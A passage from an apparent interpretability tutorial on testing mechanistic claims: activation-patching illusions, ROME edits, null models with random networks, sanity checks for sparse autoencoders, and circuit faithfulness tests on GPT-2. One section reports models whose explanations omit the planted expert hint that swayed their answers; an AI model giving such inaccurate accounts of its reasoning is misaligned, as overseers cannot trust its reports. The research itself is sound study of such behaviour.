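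Now suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, so $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching only the first unit gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. Patching only the second replaces 0 with 0. But a researcher can also patch along the diagonal between them, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\ 1/\sqrt{2},\ 0)$. The two activations extend along this direction by $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$, so

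$$h_{\text{patched}} = (1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\ 0\right) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is now $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The same happens for any pair of inputs, because the second unit becomes $(x' - x)/2$ and the output becomes $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The patch has transferred the whole effect without changing the unit that normally carries it. It uses the difference between the first unit's values on the two inputs to activate the second unit, which is never active in a normal run.

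Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They wanted to find a direction that records whether the repeated name comes first or second, so they used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from the output. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8.

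The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has a higher logit than the correct one on average, which was the aim.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

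When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP layer's direction that can't influence the output, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. The direction in the residual stream, where "disconnected" means that the name movers can't read it, passed both checks. They also found directions with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect didn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

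They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Lin and Liu therefore list the absence of dormant pathways as an assumption of activation patching.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that patching can reveal real facts about how a network distributes information, even when the patched direction has a disconnected part. Nothing keeps the values that inputs produce out of the disconnected dimensions, so a good direction will usually have such a part too.

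They use the toy network to show that Makelov and colleagues' test can reject the right answer. The third unit's direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full increase to 5, so the third unit fails the test even though it carries the signal.

The objection is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. The same calculation for the diagonal gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so the supposed illusion scores higher than the right answer. If the connected part has length 1, as in the formula for patching, both directions give 5. Only one direction in this network can affect the output, so the connected parts of both tested directions lie along it, and the test can't separate the illusion from the right answer on either calculation.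 This is weak evidence about GPT-2, where the output depends on hundreds of directions and removing the disconnected part affected the two tested directions very differently.

Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. In their own work they routinely see much higher success rates, such as about 85% with the Alpaca model. They conclude that Makelov and colleagues' search failed to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so one that removes nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They also found a stronger version of the effect with factual prompts, where patching along one direction often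 changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole layer.

The two groups agree on how such a patch works but disagree about what it shows. The MLP layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, in which case patching along one direction would separate them. Wu and colleagues would find this hidden structure interesting. Makelov and colleagues can't rule it out, but they think it unlikely that so many layers would contain signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since random weights give the same result. They also admit that their toy network doesn't settle the question, because rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the true carrier of the input.

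The result with random weights is strong evidence that a changed output alone is not a reliable guide to what the network normally does. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, since everything an earlier layer contributes at a position has to pass through it. They also recommend using other experiments to confirm which components write to a direction and which read it.

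### Where a fact matters and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues also used their results to edit facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". One might expect such an edit to work best in the layer that stores the fact.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. According to Makelov and colleagues, the paper found that the editing method ROME can work even in layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where a fact is stored, and finding a location by patching doesn't show which layer to edit.

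The form of the edit helps to explain this. ROME replaces the layer's output weights $W$ with $W + ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. For an activation $x$, the layer now produces

$$(W + ab^\top)x = Wx + (b \cdot x)\,a$$

Suppose $b \cdot x$ is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for other subjects, and $a$ pushes the model towards "Rome". The edited layer then adds $a$ whenever the text is about the Eiffel Tower, whatever $Wx$ contributed before the edit. For the edit to work, the layer has to receive something that identifies the subject, and later layers have to respond to $a$, but the original fact can be stored anywhere in the model.

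Makelov and colleagues connect this to dormant pathways. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. In the layers they tested, removing the disconnected part of the direction reduced the score to below 0.001. The intervention therefore relied on the same kind of combination as the diagonal in the toy network.

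Zhang and Nanda's results suggest a second explanation for the mismatch, that the original location was less certain than it seemed. The two explanations could both be true. Even if we knew exactly where the model recalls a fact, another layer might be better to edit, because recalling the old answer and forcing a new one are different tasks. A more direct way to choose a layer is to compare edits in several of them.

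The answer may also depend on what counts as a good edit. Makelov and colleagues note that editing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. An edited model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still give directions to it from the Louvre. Their score measures only the new answer, so it doesn't show whether editing the right location would produce more consistent changes.

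### Controls that match the intervention

A random intervention is a useful control, but it may be too easy to beat. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, complain that many interventions affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or have the same effect as interventions on very different features. A control should therefore resemble the real intervention in everything except the property the researcher claims to be changing.

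In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tries to build such controls. Models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made the three main models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that option. Yet when asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The question was whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice even when the explanation didn't mention it.

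In one model, Eftekharizadeh found directions that predicted the expert's choice with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Intervening along them had a larger effect than intervening along random directions with matching geometry, in all three repeats. Many papers would have stopped there, but Eftekharizadeh also fitted control directions by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. These control directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the expert's choice, and Eftekharizadeh doesn't treat the remainder as enough to establish that the explanation used that choice.

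The paper uses a similar control for activation patching. Copying an activation from another run may change the output regardless of what the activation contains, so Eftekharizadeh also copies activations from runs in which the expert named a different option and from neutral runs of the same length. Only the difference between these results can count as evidence that the named option matters.

Another check is to measure how much each intervention changes the activations. Patching along two directions of length 1 can produce edits of different sizes, because the size of an edit also depends on how much the activations differ along each direction. In the paper's only positive result, one measure in a fourth model passed the scrambled-label control, but the real and control edits differed in size, which might explain the result.

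These controls are hard to pass, and failing one doesn't show that a model ignores the information. The model might use it in another layer, or in a form that the chosen direction misses. Eftekharizadeh therefore describes a failed test as "not established". Eftekharizadeh also fixed the layers and the strength of the interventions before looking at the test results, because otherwise a researcher could keep trying new settings until one passed.

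## Would the same analysis find something in a random network?

For the controls, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels but kept the same network. Researchers can also run the same analysis on a null model, a system that can't contain the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. If the result is similar, it isn't evidence of the mechanism.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

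The best-known test of this kind comes from neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009). They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). A standard analysis of the time found places in the scan where the signal was related to the task.

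The error came from running so many tests. Bennett and colleagues note that a typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, the small cubes that make up the image. The usual analysis tests each voxel separately and computes a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. If there were no effect anywhere, about 5% of the voxels, or 6,500, would still have a p-value below 0.05, and about 130 would have one below 0.001.

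The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold would be 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the aim was to persuade the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected statistics to start correcting them.

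Interpretability researchers also run many tests at once. Someone who tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about seven false positives.

### Film reviews in a network with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. In each layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether each one correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

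A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, which were individually weak, but not the probe's success, because the probe really can predict sentiment. A random BERT still gives each word its own vector, which is arbitrary but the same every time the word appears. The averaged activations therefore reflect which words a sentence contains, and the probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Its success doesn't show that BERT had worked out the sentiment.

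Adebayo and colleagues popularised the use of random networks as a check in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, so their plausibility was no evidence about what the classifier had learned. Li and colleagues' non-linear Othello probe did much better on this kind of test, making far fewer errors on the trained network than on a random one.

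### How large is the gain?

In a hypothetical test, a sentiment probe on a trained network has an accuracy of 0.88. The same procedure on twenty networks with different random weights gives an average accuracy of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Guessing would give 0.50.

$$\text{gain over guessing} = 0.88 - 0.50 = 0.38$$

$$\text{gain over random networks} = 0.88 - 0.70 = 0.18$$

A probe can get 0.20 of the first figure from an untrained network, so the relevant gain for claims about what the trained network learned is 0.18.

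*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value for this comparison:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

If none of the twenty reaches 0.88, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. It can't go any lower with twenty networks, even though the trained network is six standard deviations ahead. With 100 random networks, the minimum is about 0.0099.

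Multiple comparisons matter here too. If the researcher tests 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and reaching it takes at least 239 random networks. The researcher can use fewer by comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network, because that is a single test.

If the trained network beats every random network, the input and the architecture alone don't explain the result. This doesn't prove a mechanism, because training may have made a correlated property, such as a film's genre, easier to read, and the network may not use what the probe finds.

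A network that fails the test may still contain the information and use it. The words of a review may already reveal its sentiment, and a trained network could use that information without making it easier for a probe to read.

The same paper ran this test with 100 random networks on three tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small language model built for research. The random versions of this model kept the trained word vectors, from which a probe could already explain about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly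 better than the random ones, though the difference was highly significant, reaching about 25 standard deviations by the end of the network.

### Which random network?

Randomising every weight is only one option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models that preserve different parts of the trained network.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question it helps answer |
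|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Could the text and the architecture alone produce the result? |
| All weights random except the word vectors | Also the trained word vectors | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block random | All the other trained weights | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | The lengths of the activations and the angles between them | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
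| Early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training | Architecture and starting weights | Was the result there before the model learned the behaviour? |

The right control depends on the claim. Rotating the activations is no use for testing a linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy. But it is a good test of the claim that individual neurons have clear meanings, because the neurons are not special if random mixtures of them look just as meaningful.

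Randomising one block can disrupt later blocks, as an ablation can, so it is safer to measure directly after the random block.

Most of these comparisons take little compute. They don't require retraining the language model, and rotating the activations or randomising a block takes at most one extra run per input.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on the activations of each version:

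- the fully trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept
- a control in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, so that a feature had nothing consistent to respond to

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing (judging whether marked tokens fit the label). In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where they tried it.

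One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning. Its top examples were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics running shoes. Such a feature is easy to label and predict, so it can get a high score.

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in the random models features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well. They don't claim that this spread directly measures how abstract a feature is, but it shows a difference that the average scores didn't.

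Average interpretability scores sometimes differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and others in which the scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. They also cite work on chess games by Karvonen and others, who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure with trained networks than with random ones.

### Structure that random layers pass on

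One reply is that an SAE on a random network may be finding something real. Suppose each input vector $x$ combines a few features from a large set, so that $x = Dz$. The columns of $D$ are the features' directions, and $z$ holds their strengths, most of which are zero. A layer that multiplies $x$ by random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that recovers $z$ correctly describes structure that was already in the text.

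Real layers aren't purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also tried small random networks with a non-linear step. The networks seemed to preserve the structure and sometimes made the activations easier to express with a few features, even when the input was noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the scores on random transformers come mostly from structure in the text or from structure the random layers add.

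The reply defends SAEs well against the charge that they invent features. But it also means a high score can come from the text or the architecture, so the score alone isn't evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder contains each feature's direction. In two versions, they fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a third, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

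The table shows results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best feature for a concept. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
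| Directions kept near random ones | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automatic interpretability, and the version kept near random directions scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs.

That claim is too strong, because the paper's headline comparisons use the best baseline for each measure, random directions for probing and near-random ones for editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. In the paper's significance tests across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs did better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

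The near-random baseline also has more room to learn than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For a direction of length 1, the part that training can choose freely has a length of up to

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

A direction could therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free part to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. The editing score fell much further with completely random directions, so it does seem to depend on learned directions.

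Even so, many of the gaps are so small that a good score alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. The probing result is partly another case of multiple comparisons, because the test picks the best of this SAE's 73,728 features for each concept, and some will do well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

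A measure can even score a random system above a trained one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAEs trained on image data with an untrained SAE and with random activations. One existing measure, CKNNA, scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. Before using a measure to rank SAEs, researchers should check that it ranks trained SAEs above untrained ones.

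### Would another sample give the same circuit?

A result can be stronger than those from every random network and still change when the researcher uses different sentences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the results of automatic circuit discovery change in this way. The methods they studied estimate how important each connection between components is on each sentence, average these estimates across sentences, and keep the connections with the highest averages as the circuit.

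They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were sentences like the one about Mary and John, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in at least one of them}}$$

Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or about 0.54.

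Méloux and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the sample. They made 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing sentences from it at random, allowing repeats, until each version matched the original's size. They then searched for a circuit with each version. The average overlap between these circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 when they generated new datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. This order is surprising, because one would expect new sentences to change a circuit at least as much as resampled ones. The averages don't cover quite the same tasks, since the subject-verb sentences weren't paraphrased.

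Part of the instability comes from real variation between sentences. When each connection in GPT-2 small was patched individually, the standard deviation of its effect across sentences was often about half the average effect. Patching every connection takes too long in most projects, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, which predict how the output would respond to a small change. The standard deviation of these estimates was often larger than their average. A few sentences can then determine whether a connection close to the cutoff is included in the circuit.

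The researcher's settings also had a large effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned version of Llama. On the task about years, six of the seven circuits were about equally faithful, each giving a different answer from the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, but one of these six had an overlap of only 0.086 with the central circuit used for comparison.

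The lowest overlap on the Mary and John sentences was 0.071, but this is weaker evidence of a problem with otherwise good circuits. The circuits for these sentences were already poor explanations, since they had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if that average is at least 0.8. They also ask researchers to report how the circuit changes with other reasonable settings.

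The tests covered one family of methods on three simple tasks, and the overlap measure counts every connection equally. A circuit could therefore have a stable core of important connections and still get a low score because the minor ones vary. Low overlap may also come from a small dataset or noisy estimates, in which case more data or better estimates should help. Neither will help if the overlap is low because several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

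## How is a complete explanation put to a test it could fail?

A circuit can be the wrong explanation even if a circuit search returns it on every resampled dataset. To test the explanation, researchers have to work out what it predicts and look for a result that would contradict it.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers often form an intuition from a few pictures or neurons, then assume without checking that the examples are typical and that the method reflects something real about the network.

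Intuition is especially unreliable in high dimensions. Most values on a bell curve lie near the average, but an image made of many such values almost always lies far from the average image. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels that vary independently around mid-grey, each with a standard deviation of 1. Its distance from a plain grey image will be about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, and almost never below 97. Leavitt and Morcos show how this can mislead with an example from Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise. Software that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, although the images that activate it look like television static.

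### From a vague claim to a refutable one

Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a hypothesis step by step. Their example is about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more to one kind of input, such as curves, than to others.

| Strength | Hypothesis | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is so vague that no result could refute it |
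| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | Some may exist by chance, or exist without mattering |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | Names an experiment and a result that would refute it |
| Strong | Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a "curve" direction should do more damage | Predicts where the damage will occur and how it will vary, and tests a rival explanation |

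Leavitt and Morcos present the strong version as separating what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both of its experiments are ablations, and they note elsewhere that ablating single neurons can't show sufficiency. Self-repair can also hide an ablation's effect. In earlier work they avoided some of these problems by training networks with a penalty on neurons that favour particular classes of input. The networks largely didn't need such neurons, and reducing selectivity sometimes improved their performance.

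The same approach works for the sentence about Mary and John, where a specific claim is that GPT-2 small avoids "John" because that name occurs twice. If so, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should make the model choose "John" more often, and adding one that repeats "John" again should not. If both additions had the same effect, the claim would be wrong. The vaguer claim that the model understands who receives the drink is hard to refute, because any mistake could count as imperfect understanding.

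Wang and colleagues made this comparison by inserting a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the final clause.

| Sentences | Mean logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| "John" occurs once more | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| "Mary" occurs once more | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction held, but the error rate of 23.4% fits neither of the rules that Wang and colleagues proposed. The three-step algorithm discards repeated names, so it has none left to output, and the error rate should be near 50%. The simpler rule, based on the subject of the last clause, still gives "Mary", so the extra sentence should have no effect. The result also isn't strong evidence for their particular circuit, since any explanation in which repetition counts against a name leads to the same prediction. They acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences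 without the circuit.

### How the circuit is supposed to work

The full explanation is much more specific than "the model avoids repeated names". It assigns 26 attention heads to seven groups, and each head acts at particular words. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position.
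2. Previous-token heads have copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" use it to find "went", which gives them the same position by another route.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pass on the position of the first one, along with the name itself. The position has the larger effect.
4. Name movers, also at "to", therefore attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to.

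The other two groups are the negative name movers and the eight backups that take over when the regular name movers are ablated.

Wang and colleagues tested some of these roles separately. To check whether name movers copy names, they took the residual stream at each name after the first layer's block of neurons and passed it directly through a head's weights. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

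They didn't try to explain the blocks of neurons (MLPs). The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated, so even a perfect result would show only that the explanation of the attention heads is complete.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by comparing its average logit difference with the full model's. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages. Below, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $K$ is any set of heads from the circuit.

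- Faithfulness means that the circuit performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If so, the two should still perform alike after losing the same heads, and $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$.
- Minimality means that every head $v$ in the circuit matters. For each one there should be some $K$ such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference, which is $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$.

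Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 3. A circuit containing only route 1 is perfectly faithful, because its logit difference matches the full model's ($3 - 3 = 0$). But if a researcher removes route 1 from both the model and the circuit, the model still gets 3 through route 2 while the circuit gets 0, so the circuit is incomplete.

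A circuit containing both routes is complete. It is also minimal, even though removing one part of route 1 has no effect while route 2 is intact. Once route 2 is gone, removing the same part lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

The real circuit did well on faithfulness, recovering 87% of the model's performance. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets of heads, or one whole group, produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues then used a greedy search to build up $K$ one step at a time, trying to make the gap as large as possible. The search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence), so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The sets it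 found usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain what they had in common.

Every head passed the minimality test, but the standard was low. The smallest contributions were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, closer than that of the circuit they proposed. Removing random sets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

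### Why 87% is not a property of the circuit alone

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit again with small changes to the method.

| Change | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Higher |
| Use activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower, though not clearly so when ablating connections |
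| Ablate at every word, without the circuit's distinctions between positions | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement activations | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name ("John and Mary") | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0% and others above 100%. Miller and colleagues were most concerned by the test that ablated connections and kept track of word positions. It best matched what the original researchers had claimed, but its median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did.

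The choice in the last row of the table can change the score substantially. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100% if the researcher averages first. If the researcher first calculates a percentage for each sentence, the results are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

Averaging first hides how badly the circuit matches the model on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large when the model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Even without these outliers, the circuit reproduced the model's preference on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst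 cases as well as the average.

Two other published circuits were sensitive to the method. One was for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, while guessing would give 33%. The replacements carried the wrong sport into the model. The circuit did far better with average activations. The low score doesn't refute the original claim, because the researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find every component involved.

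Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate because they test circuits on different tasks. A circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever makes the model expect a name at all, while one tested with averages over similar sentences only needs to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no single best circuit until the researcher specifies the ablation. But the choice of task doesn't justify a circuit whose preference matches the model's on average but is far too strong on some sentences and far too weak on others.

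### Comparing circuits with an ideal and with chance

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary set of components would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the criteria into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the inputs, with 40% to 60% acceptable.
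- Independence: when the circuit is missing, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. Each real connection should have a larger effect than 90% of these.

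They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that converts a program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the right circuit is known. The Induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The Greater-Than circuit, in GPT-2 small, chooses an end year later than the start year.

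| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit did better) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass (identical to the model) | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the Docstring circuit passes minimality. They list it as passing in their main results, but in an appendix they report that fewer than half of its connections stand out from irrelevant ones and that only the Induction and Tracr circuits pass.

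The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference, so a circuit that scores 0.01 lower than the model on every input fails completely, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half passes. A circuit can also pass equivalence or independence because there is too little data to detect a problem. The Induction test used only 40 sequences of text, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

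A circuit that falls short of the ideal may still be much better than chance. Shi and colleagues compared the four circuits from trained models with random circuits of different sizes. The Mary and John and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole model. The Induction and Docstring circuits outperformed random circuits 30% the size of the model.

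Results from ablating the circuits were harder to interpret. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating random connections from the rest of the model. But for the Mary and John circuit and the Greater-Than circuit, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when the original activations were replaced with activations from altered sentences, but not when they were replaced with zeros, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage done by ablating it.

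Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that every head in the Mary and John circuit matters. Wang and colleagues tested each head after removing others, which can reveal the importance of a backup. Shi and colleagues tested each connection with the rest of the circuit in place, so they would count either of two redundant connections as unnecessary. Some of the removable 20% may therefore be backups.

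### Causal scrubbing

All of these tests remove components or connections. They can show that a head matters, but not that it carries the information the researchers say it does. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduces a method that also tests what information a head carries. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations a researcher can swap without changing the model's behaviour.

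Miller and colleagues illustrate the idea with a component that supposedly detects even numbers, and it is easy to extend their example. Suppose a small network reads two digits and outputs whether their sum is odd or even. The hypothesis is that unit A records only whether the first digit is even, unit B records only whether the second is even, and the output depends on whether the two agree. The test has four steps:

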